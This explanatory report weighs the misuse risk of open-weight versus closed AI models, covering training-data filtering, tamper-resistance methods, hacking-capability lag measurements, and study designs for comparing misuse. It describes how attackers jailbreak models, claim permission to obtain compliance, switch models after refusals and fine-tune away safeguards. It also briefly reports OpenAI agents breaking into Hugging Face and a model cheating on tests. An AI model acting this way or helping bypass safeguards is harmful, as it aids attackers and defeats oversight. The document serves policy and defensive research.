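Moonshot tried a filter of this kind on Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It had found hacking material, including exercises in finding security flaws, in two later phases of training. These were mid-training, when a model reads more specialised text, and reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives rewards. The company removed the hacking material from both phases and kept the general coding material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

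K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5 per cent. The previous model scored 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain over the old one, which would have been 57.5 points without the filter. Most of the improvement in hacking probably came with better general coding and reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

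The scores also apply only to K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it. The comparison does not show how much of the lost ability would come back if somebody fine-tuned the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. Moonshot may also have started filtering late. If the data for the first and longest phase of training included material about hacking, the model could have kept some of that knowledge.

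Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like other standards that compare a model with its rivals, this one permits more capability as the rivals improve. The commitment is still a real concession for a company that competes on ability, and a rare case of a developer deliberately making an open model worse at something customers might pay for.

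A filter that worked perfectly on hacking would also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at. If every open model had such a filter, a company in Hugging Face's position in July would have no open model able to analyse the attack.

### Training a model to resist changes

A developer can also try to make the weights harder to modify. One method simulates the attack during training. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful material, measures how quickly the harmful ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt works more slowly. Other methods try to disrupt how the model internally processes a dangerous subject. Many of these are forms of machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge a model already has.

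Safeguards in published weights have held up poorly so far. Researchers who invent these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attack the same defences, even the best have lasted only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that people could undo the existing methods in minutes with dozens of examples. Making a model resist for longer usually weakens its general knowledge and makes its writing less fluent.

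The two sets of results probably differ because of how researchers test. A team that trains a model against one kind of attack tends to test it against something similar, whereas an outsider can try anything. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, or starting earlier, while the model is still acquiring its basic knowledge. They also consider the possibility that no method applied after training can remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

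Combining unlearning with filtering might still be useful. In *Deep Ignorance*, some unlearning methods stopped a model from using dangerous text that a user supplied, which filtering alone could not do. However, fine-tuning removed that protection, so it would help on a hosted copy but not on one that an attacker could modify.

### Putting risky knowledge in removable parts

Modular training tries to avoid the problem of removing knowledge that has spread through the whole model. In ordinary training, any document can change any weight:

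new weight = old weight − *η* × *g*

Here *g*, the gradient, measures how the model's error would change if the weight increased slightly, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. The model's knowledge of viruses ends up mixed with its knowledge of cooking and law.

A method called gradient routing adds a switch, *m*, to the calculation:

new weight = old weight − *η* × *m* × *g*

The developer reserves some of the weights for a dangerous subject. When the model is trained on a document labelled as dangerous, *m* is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for the others, so the document changes only the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

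In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in work from Anthropic's research programmes. They trained small models on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. When some of the labels were wrong, their method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model can learn from it, but with this method the reserved weights tend to absorb much of the content even when the document is unlabelled. Restoring the lost biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a common unlearning method.

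If the method works for large models, a developer could train one model, publish its weights without the risky part, and offer the complete version to vetted biologists through an API. With filtering, it would have to train a second model to do this. As with a filtered model, someone with the right material could still teach the published version the subject again. Hacking would also remain a difficult case, since the developer would have to decide which programming knowledge belonged in the removable part.

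Wikipedia is also a far easier test than a commercial model's training data. Its articles have clear subjects, and a small model trained on them cannot do anything dangerous, whether or not it has learned biology. The experiment supports the mechanism, but someone has to repeat it with a model that has dangerous abilities to remove.

### What researchers still cannot do

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight models, several of which concern knowledge that a developer thought it had kept out of the model. A model can sometimes infer a general fact from scattered pieces of information, so harmless documents might together teach it something dangerous. Nobody has a theory that predicts when this will happen in a leading model. Developers may find out only at the end of a long and expensive training run, and might then have to start again.

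Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker would get an answer that doesn't work. Models do not yet give the false answer reliably when the question is asked in different ways. The method can also cause errors on related subjects, so a chemist who asked an innocent question might get a wrong answer.

Testing is also limited. In a March 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it with fine-tuning before release. Most studies of how well safeguards hold up look only at fine-tuning, but compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. A defence that survives one kind of change can fail against another, and no standard set of tests covers them all.

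*Deep Ignorance* and the list share some authors, so the list's favourable view of filtering is not independent. But *Deep Ignorance* openly acknowledges the limits of its method. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in both, named filtering as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. The other was an audit before release, in which testers have full access to the weights and try to make the model as harmful as they can.

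## How long withholding weights delays the spread of a capability

Anthropic can keep Claude's weights private, ban attackers and block requests about hacking, but none of this affects an attacker who has an equally good open-weight model. These controls prevent misuse only until a model without them can do the same work. The capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level of ability that a closed model already has.

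Everyone in the dispute needs to know the lag between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in one with published weights. If the lag were ten years, keeping weights private could protect people for a decade, but if it were a week, a developer that withheld a model would give up the benefits of publishing it for almost no protection. The lag also limits how long closing an account can stop someone who is willing to switch models. People who judge a release by its marginal risk would see little added risk in publishing another such model once the lag has ended.

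### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute made its first public estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It gave both kinds of model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. A data analyst with little security training could solve the easiest tasks, while the hardest required ten years' experience. For each open model, the Institute then looked for a closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

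Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a single long attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The strongest closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly finished the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

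The Institute concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The new estimate rests on only two open models. The Institute gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or have lost track of a long plan. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the models would probably do worse against a well-run company. The Institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also warned that its results did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

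The open models were much cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and the open model V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts at such tasks with V4-Pro. So when an open model catches up, misuse may become more common than it was with the closed one.

### American tests of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

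CAISI, the Institute's American counterpart, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines the results of several tests by assuming that a model's chance of solving a task, *p*, depends on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated every model's ability and every task's difficulty together from all the results, so it could compare models that had not taken exactly the same tests. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

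UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company by itself if someone gave it a way into the company's network.

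K3 was much weaker at ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 for none.

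The evaluators had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers, including criminals, have to get past those filters. An open model could therefore become an attacker's best option before it matches the closed model's full ability, in which case the measured lag overstates how long the attacker has to wait.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a month after K3. Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench 410 times, and it produced a complete exploit 50 times. Mythos Preview did so 56 times out of 410, Tom's Hardware reports, a difference small enough to be chance. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 per cent of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. K3, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every task, according to Kumari.

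Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large improvement, judging GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai published the two models only ten weeks apart. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 140 days later, on 25 August. By Anthropic's comparison, an open model took about four and a half months to match the jump that the UK Institute had been unsure about. GLM-5.3 did not match the closed models of August, which had improved further. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57 per cent on ExploitBench in early July, while the top American models averaged 76 per cent later that month.

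A test by the security company Irregular makes GLM-5.3 look further behind. Irregular gave it 13 attacks, each with several interdependent stages, and it completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and that it followed a progression closed models had begun eight months earlier with GPT-5.2. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models have completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests.

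Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 had memorised a lot of open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful bug-finding runs that Irregular examined, the model used code recalled from training, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to support what it had already found. A high score on open-source code may therefore exaggerate how well a model would do on a company's private software. Closed models also use memorised code, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes the lag look shorter than it is.

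### Why the estimates differ

More recent figures cover general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well as an open model to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it in November. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind in the length of tasks they can complete. By its figures, closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so at any one time they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can.

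| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Long attack on a network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Anthropic's comparison | Writing exploits | GLM-5.3 | About 4.5 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | Leading open models | 6 to 7 months |
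| Mozilla | Length of task | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 2 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills. Open models seem closer to the frontier at writing a single exploit than at sustaining a long attack, and a real intruder often needs to do both.

The measured gap also depends on the age of the test. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Mythos Preview 93, so that test alone would show almost no gap. On CAISI's private software test, where models still had room to improve, they scored 42 and 80. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of tests can measure the gap over several years.

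The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day between open releases. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, the public gets an ability longer after a closed developer first has it than any of these figures suggest.

The best-supported range for the delay in hacking ability is 4 to 7 months. Raschka's two-month figure is for general ability, and K3.1 Pro may be further behind in hacking because Moonshot filtered hacking material out of its training data.

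The lag also depends mostly on Chinese developers, whose progress Amodei attributes partly to distillation. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December. So the lag would stay about the same if the United States stopped its own companies from publishing weights.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic expected other models to catch up with Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing was meant to use the lag for defence, by having Anthropic's partners find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws, and that comparable models "have now arrived."

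Anthropic's figure counts the flaws that the partners found but doesn't show how many have been repaired. Mozilla's 271 Firefox flaws were both found and repaired, but Mozilla employs the people who write Firefox and can send users a new version automatically. The partners also looked at software that other people maintain, where repairs can take much longer to reach users. A count of installed repairs would be a much better measure of what the 140 days achieved.

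Publishing a repair can even help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack people who have not updated. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would increase over the following months.

Anthropic later showed how cheap such an attack could be. It gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known Chrome flaws, one of them recently disclosed. Kumari reports that the model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and 20 minutes of a person's attention. Finding thousands of flaws early therefore protects people who update quickly, but it could leave others worse off if open models become able to exploit the flaws before those people install the fixes.

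Only Glasswing partners had this head start. A small company outside the programme could start checking its own software with a model this strong once Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but by then attackers could use GLM-5.3 too.

### What it is worth to be able to withdraw a model

A made-up example shows how the lag affects the value of keeping control. Suppose a new closed model has a 10 per cent chance of proving dangerous. If it does, people who misuse it cause one unit of harm a month until defences are ready at the end of month 14.

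If the developer never withdraws the model, or can't because it has published the weights, the expected harm is 10% × 14 = 1.4 units. If it discovers the danger and withdraws the model at the end of month 2, the expected harm falls to 10% × 2 = 0.2 units.

Now suppose that another company publishes an equally dangerous open model at the end of month 6. Attackers have the closed model for two months, nothing for four, and the open model for the last eight. The expected harm is 10% × (2 + 8) = 1.0, so withdrawing the model prevents only 0.4 units instead of 1.2. In general:

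Harm prevented = *p* × *h* × (*t* − *w*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *h* is the harm per month, *w* is the month of withdrawal, and *t* is the month when an open equivalent appears or defences are ready, whichever comes first. If the developer needs six months to discover the danger, withdrawal prevents no harm. Discovery can take that long, since Anthropic took about seven months to recognise one of its own models' break-ins in its transcripts.

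The example assumes that attackers do as much harm with the open model as with the closed one. They could do more with the open model, because it is cheaper and has no outside filters, or less, if its developer has removed some of the dangerous knowledge.

### Months for hacking, perhaps years for biology

The result changes a lot with the time that defenders need. The table keeps the other numbers the same:

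| Defences ready | Expected harm if nobody withdraws the model | Withdrawn in month 2, no open equivalent | Withdrawn in month 2, open equivalent in month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Month 14 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Month 60 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.6 |

Much of computer security fits the first row. If a browser company can take five months or less to find and repair the flaws that a model could exploit, a six-month lag is long enough, and withdrawing the model prevents 60 per cent of the harm. Old hospital equipment that nobody updates is closer to the second or third row.

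A Lawfare column on cybersecurity describes keeping dangerous models away from attackers as "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on better security. The lag measurements support the first claim if the aim is to keep such models away permanently. But a delay of a few months still prevents some harm, and it prevents more if governments follow the column's recommendation, because better security means defenders are ready sooner.

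Biology may be closer to the last row, if Amodei is right that defending a population against a new virus would take years. In that row, withdrawing the model prevents 0.4 of 6.0 units, or about 7 per cent, if an open equivalent appears in month 6, and 5.8 units if none ever appears. A developer that withholds a model dangerous in biology therefore achieves little unless other developers also withhold theirs or remove the dangerous knowledge before publishing.

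One successful attack could cause most of the biological harm, so even a four-month delay might matter a great deal if DNA suppliers started screening orders during that time.

The lag in biology is also much less certain. The UK Institute warned readers not to apply its hacking figures to anything else. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded how often and how fully it answered, but did not check whether the answers were right. One clue is that gpt-oss roughly matched o3, a closed model less than four months older, in OpenAI's biology tests. But OpenAI made both models and rated neither High in biology.

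## What a fair comparison of harm from open and closed models would need

The capability lag shows when attackers can get an ability from an open-weight model, but not how much harm they then do with it. Counting the crimes people have committed with open and closed models could give a badly wrong comparison, because investigators learn about some of these crimes far more often than others. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones, and call for more research on their effects.

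### How unequal detection can reverse a ranking

A closed developer sees some of its customers' misuse because it runs the system, as CBS News points out, while the developer of a downloaded model cannot see what people do with it on their own machines. Flashpoint, which sells security research, describes criminals in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) moving to private set-ups where defenders cannot see them writing malware or phishing messages.

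Suppose that in one year people commit 1,000 crimes with closed models and 2,000 with open ones:

| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes committed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that investigators record the crime and the model | 40% | 5% |
| Crimes on record | 400 | 100 |

The records would show four times as many crimes involving closed models as open ones, when open models were really involved in twice as many. An analyst who knew the detection rates could correct the counts by dividing by them, which gives 1,000 crimes for closed models (400 / 0.4) and 2,000 for open ones (100 / 0.05). But nobody knows the rate for open models. If it were above 10 per cent instead of 5, closed models would have been involved in more crimes. At 25 per cent, for example, the 100 recorded crimes would represent only 400 actual ones.

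The detection rate is easier to estimate for a closed service. Attackers sometimes leave their own records exposed on the internet. Researchers could collect the accounts named in those records and ask the host how many it had already banned. If it had banned 8 of 20, its detection rate would be about 40 per cent, at least for careless attackers. Researchers couldn't do this for a privately run model, because there is no host to ask.

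Even a perfect count would not show that publishing the weights caused the difference. The strongest models are closed, so a skilled attacker may choose one for its ability. Some models also have many more users, both honest and dishonest, than others. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites Mozilla's finding that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. If attackers there also mostly used Chinese models, the reason might just be that those models are popular with everyone. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, though, and nobody publishes comparable figures for all AI use, including use of private copies.

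### Which model did the attacker run?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and nobody had jailbroken them. OpenAI said most of the activity came from a research model it had never released. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it did not know whether the intruder had used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and neither was right. The Record wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

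Most victims never learn which model an attacker used. The security company CrowdStrike examined a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that ran mostly on DeepSeek, but it could not identify a second model that the attackers used, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Criminals also mislabel what they sell. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. An investigator who believed the advertisement would have attributed its customers' crimes to the wrong kind of model.

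### What the records from 2025 and 2026 contain

The largest set of cases from a closed developer covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, chose these accounts because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their methods. They do not give the total number of banned accounts or of Claude users, so readers cannot calculate a rate of misuse. The share of attackers they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

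Cisco's security researchers studied AI chat logs that hackers had accidentally exposed and found mostly closed models in them, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). But Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that the logs came from machines running applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which save a history of the user's prompts. A search for these histories will mostly find people who use closed models.

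Other samples lean towards open models. Cairn is a free program that lets an AI model carry out a break-in step by step, using whichever model the attacker connects. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes 25 operations that attackers ran with Cairn in August and September. Thirteen used GLM-5.2, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three models are open-weight, and none refused. A single person or small team probably ran all 25 operations, so the figures mostly show what one team preferred.

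The FBI has wider data. It warned on 13 November that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems it had analysed, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes the FBI as saying that attackers use these models because they are capable and cheap, and show no visible guardrails when an attacker describes the work as a security test. The FBI does not list published weights as a reason, though they may help to keep the price down. The warning contains little about attackers who use other software.

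Some of these attackers didn't run the open model themselves. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, studied a hacker who used DeepSeek to find and attack vulnerable servers. Forkast reports that the hacker reached the model through DeepSeek's API. The company could therefore have closed the account, even though the weights were public. Cases like this are as much evidence about a host's weak controls as about open weights.

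Forkast adds that the hacker chose DeepSeek because the safeguards on Claude and OpenAI's models had blocked the attacks. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. Unit 42 found only limited testing of Claude Code, which it thought consistent with comparing products, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that Unit 42 could not establish whether the hacker had used OpenAI's Codex because the chat logs were missing. The attacks that DeepSeek led all failed. The hacker stole data from three organisations by hand, so it would be a mistake to count those thefts as harm done by the model.

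Many attackers use both open and closed models. CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups active between May and August that used versions of both Claude and DeepSeek, according to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*. Researchers could see this only because all four groups left their servers publicly accessible. More careful groups may choose different models.

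Investigators also disagree about what counts as one case. The espionage campaign that CrowdStrike examined targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike said about 140 of them were compromised but confirmed what the intruders did inside only nine, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). A database could therefore record the campaign as 1, 9, about 140 or more than 200 incidents. The OECD's incident monitor has one entry for the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Another single entry, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026), covers an entire CrowdStrike report on attackers in several countries.

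Police records are useful because they don't depend on a host noticing anything. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. But ARTEX works with Claude and GPT as well as with open models, so its use doesn't show which model the attackers used. In a separate case, an attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code to attack three South Korean banks.

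The data on fraud and abusive images are even poorer. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that people use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, but they found little systematic data on how often this happens or how serious it is. Casper and colleagues make the clearest claim about open models, which is that modified open-weight generators are the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. It is often impossible to tell from an image whether an open or a hosted model made it. A host can add a hidden label to everything its model generates, but Tse and colleagues note that a person running an open model can remove the labelling. An unlabelled image could therefore come from an open model or from a hosted one that adds no labels.

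Download figures are plentiful but don't measure harm. Alger (2026) reports that the security company ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored". People or programs had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Some of those users are criminals, and others are novelists, security researchers or people who dislike being refused. ThreatDown (2026) also found a thriving market in jailbroken access to mainstream models, so criminals still use closed models too.

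### Separating publication from controls

A fair comparison would change one thing at a time: either whether the weights are public or how well someone controls the model. Five kinds of study could do at least part of this, and different organisations hold the data for each:

| Study | Data needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| One open-weight model, hosted with and without controls | Requests, bans, and where banned users go next | Companies that host open models |
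| Closed services with strong and weak controls | Random samples of requests, judged by one team | Closed developers and their cloud partners |
| Time to detection and revocation | When misuse began, when the host noticed, when it acted | Hosts, and testers who imitate attackers |
| Misuse before and after a release or withdrawal | Dated attacks over many months | Security companies, police and banks |
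| Uplift trials | Success rates of people with different kinds of help | Developers, government institutes and laboratories |

### One open model under two sets of rules

Several companies can host the same open model, so researchers can keep the model constant and vary the controls. A host could put filters and identity checks on a random half of its new accounts. Reviewers would judge samples of requests from both halves without knowing which accounts had the controls. The host would have to log requests from both halves, because otherwise it could not see misuse in the half without controls. It would still have to stop anything seriously dangerous in either half.

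Suppose the controls cut misuse from 50 requests per million to 10. Both sides could accept that the controls work at this host, but they would disagree about what happened to the people behind the other 40 requests. If most gave up, good hosting would prevent much of the harm even though the weights were public, as supporters of controls argue. If most moved to a careless host or downloaded the model, publication would be the bigger problem, because the developer of a closed model could have refused them access to it everywhere.

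Cisco Talos found a Spanish-speaking hacker who wanted to attack small applications inside the messaging service Telegram. When the first model resisted, the hacker switched to an uncensored one, which worked through the targets quickly and in at least one case copied a database of more than 1,300 users. One case doesn't show how often people switch. To measure that, hosts would have to share information about the users they ban, which raises privacy problems and would still miss anyone who switched to a private copy of a model.

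Without random assignment, the comparison would be nearly worthless. People who plan crimes look for careless hosts, so those hosts would have more misuse even if their lack of controls made no difference.

### Strong and weak closed services

Closed services also vary in their safeguards. CrowdStrike found differences even between models from the same company, and found that attackers exploit them. Cisco Talos found that attackers rarely needed clever tricks, because many models complied once the user claimed to own the target or to have permission. A service that checked such claims could be compared with one that accepted them without checking.

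If keeping the weights private matters most, even a weakly controlled closed service should have much less misuse than an open model of similar ability and price. If the two have about the same amount of misuse, private weights achieve little without good controls. The case for controls would be weaker if strict and lax services had the same amount of misuse, because that would mean the controls companies now use don't work.

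The companies' own figures are not a fair basis for comparison, because a service that monitors its users well will report more misuse than one that does little monitoring. One outside team would have to judge random samples of conversations from every service. The samples would have to be huge, because if one conversation in 100,000 involved misuse, a million conversations would contain only about 10 cases. Software would therefore have to do most of the reading, and the companies would have to allow it. METR's team at Anthropic could not make this comparison under its present terms because it cannot see customer data.

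### The time from first misuse to cut-off

Real incidents are a poor guide to how fast hosts react, because nobody can time a host's reaction to an incident it never notices. Researchers could instead stage incidents with the host's permission. Testers would open ordinary accounts, imitate an attack on computers they own, and record when the host noticed, when it closed the account, and how long they took to regain access.

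Suppose a host catches 4 of 10 planted accounts, each after two days, and never notices the other 6. Its own records would show an average detection time of two days, although it missed most of the misuse. The study should therefore report how many of the 10 accounts still had access after a day, a week and a month.

A fair comparison would also set these times against the speed of the attacks. The FBI found that some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours from the choice of a target to privileged access. A host that took a day to act would be too late for the first victim, but it might protect most of the targets in an 11-day campaign.

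If closed developers usually cut off access within hours and the testers struggled to regain it, the result would support the case for closed weights. If the hosts of open models were just as quick, and banned users did not simply move elsewhere, it would support the view that safety depends on controls such as revocable access rather than on whether weights are published. If everyone took weeks, closed developers would be failing to use an advantage that withholding the weights gives them. Nobody can revoke access to a privately run copy, so researchers would have to measure how long police or banks took to stop crimes committed with one.

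The planted accounts might be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Stolen accounts are especially difficult because their earlier activity looks honest. Amazon found that attackers in one ARTEX campaign used stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

In one case, reported at third hand, a Latin American criminal group used Claude, Grok and an agent from Moonshot, and switched between models when one refused. The Geek's *CyberCartel использовала Claude и Grok для атак на более чем 400 организаций* reports that Anthropic blocked the group after researchers told it about the attacks, but that the researchers had not managed to reach Moonshot. This is a difference in how companies handle complaints, and it may have nothing to do with whether a model's weights are published.

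### Before and after a release or withdrawal

Researchers can also look for a change in crime when a model is released or withdrawn. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and the staged release of GLM-5.3 were natural experiments of this kind, but poor ones, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and other strong models came out around the same time as GLM-5.3.

Comparing the number of attacks before and after is not enough, because attacks may be rising anyway. A better method also follows a type of attack that the model does not help with:

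Effect of the release = (rise in attacks the model helps with) − (rise in attacks it does not help with)

If the first type rises from 100 a month to 160 and the second from 100 to 140, the estimate is 60 − 40 = 20 extra attacks a month. The method assumes that the two types would have risen by the same number without the release, and researchers can check this only by looking at earlier months.

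If attacks rose sharply when a developer published a model's weights, but had hardly risen when a closed model of the same ability went on sale, that would be good evidence that publication matters. If attacks rose with the closed model and the open one added little, that would count against this view. Misuse that stayed low after a developer withdrew a closed model would show the value of revocation, but if it recovered within days, that would suggest attackers had a substitute.

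ARTEX shows how easy it is to misread such data. Its creator removed the program from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended. The removal may have failed to curb attacks because copies were already circulating, or it may have prevented a larger rise. CrowdStrike may also have been looking harder in October, and its figures include attacks with other tools.

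Defenders can get better results where they can reach the computers that attackers depend on. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* reports that daily malicious use of Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool popular with criminals, fell by 80 per cent after Microsoft and the tool's owner moved against more than 200 malicious web domains. Measuring that fall required a count from before the campaign. A similar study of AI models would need to start counting months before a release and continue long afterwards, because criminals are slow to upgrade; the groups that CrowdStrike studied almost always used older models.

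### Uplift trials

A before-and-after study cannot measure a harm that has not happened yet. Özcan and colleagues warn that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far does not show that open models are safe. Even if some kind of attack happened at random about once a year on average, there would be a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of seeing none in three years. For biological weapons, researchers therefore have to measure what a model would let people do.

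An uplift trial does this by giving people of similar ability the same task but different help, as drug trials do with treatments. Zhang lists such trials among the three main ways to test for misuse, alongside automated tests and attacks by experts. To separate the model's ability from its safeguards, a trial would need at least three groups. Suppose each has 100 people, working on a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one:

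| Possible result | Web search only | Model with safeguards | Same model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 succeed | 15 succeed | 40 succeed |
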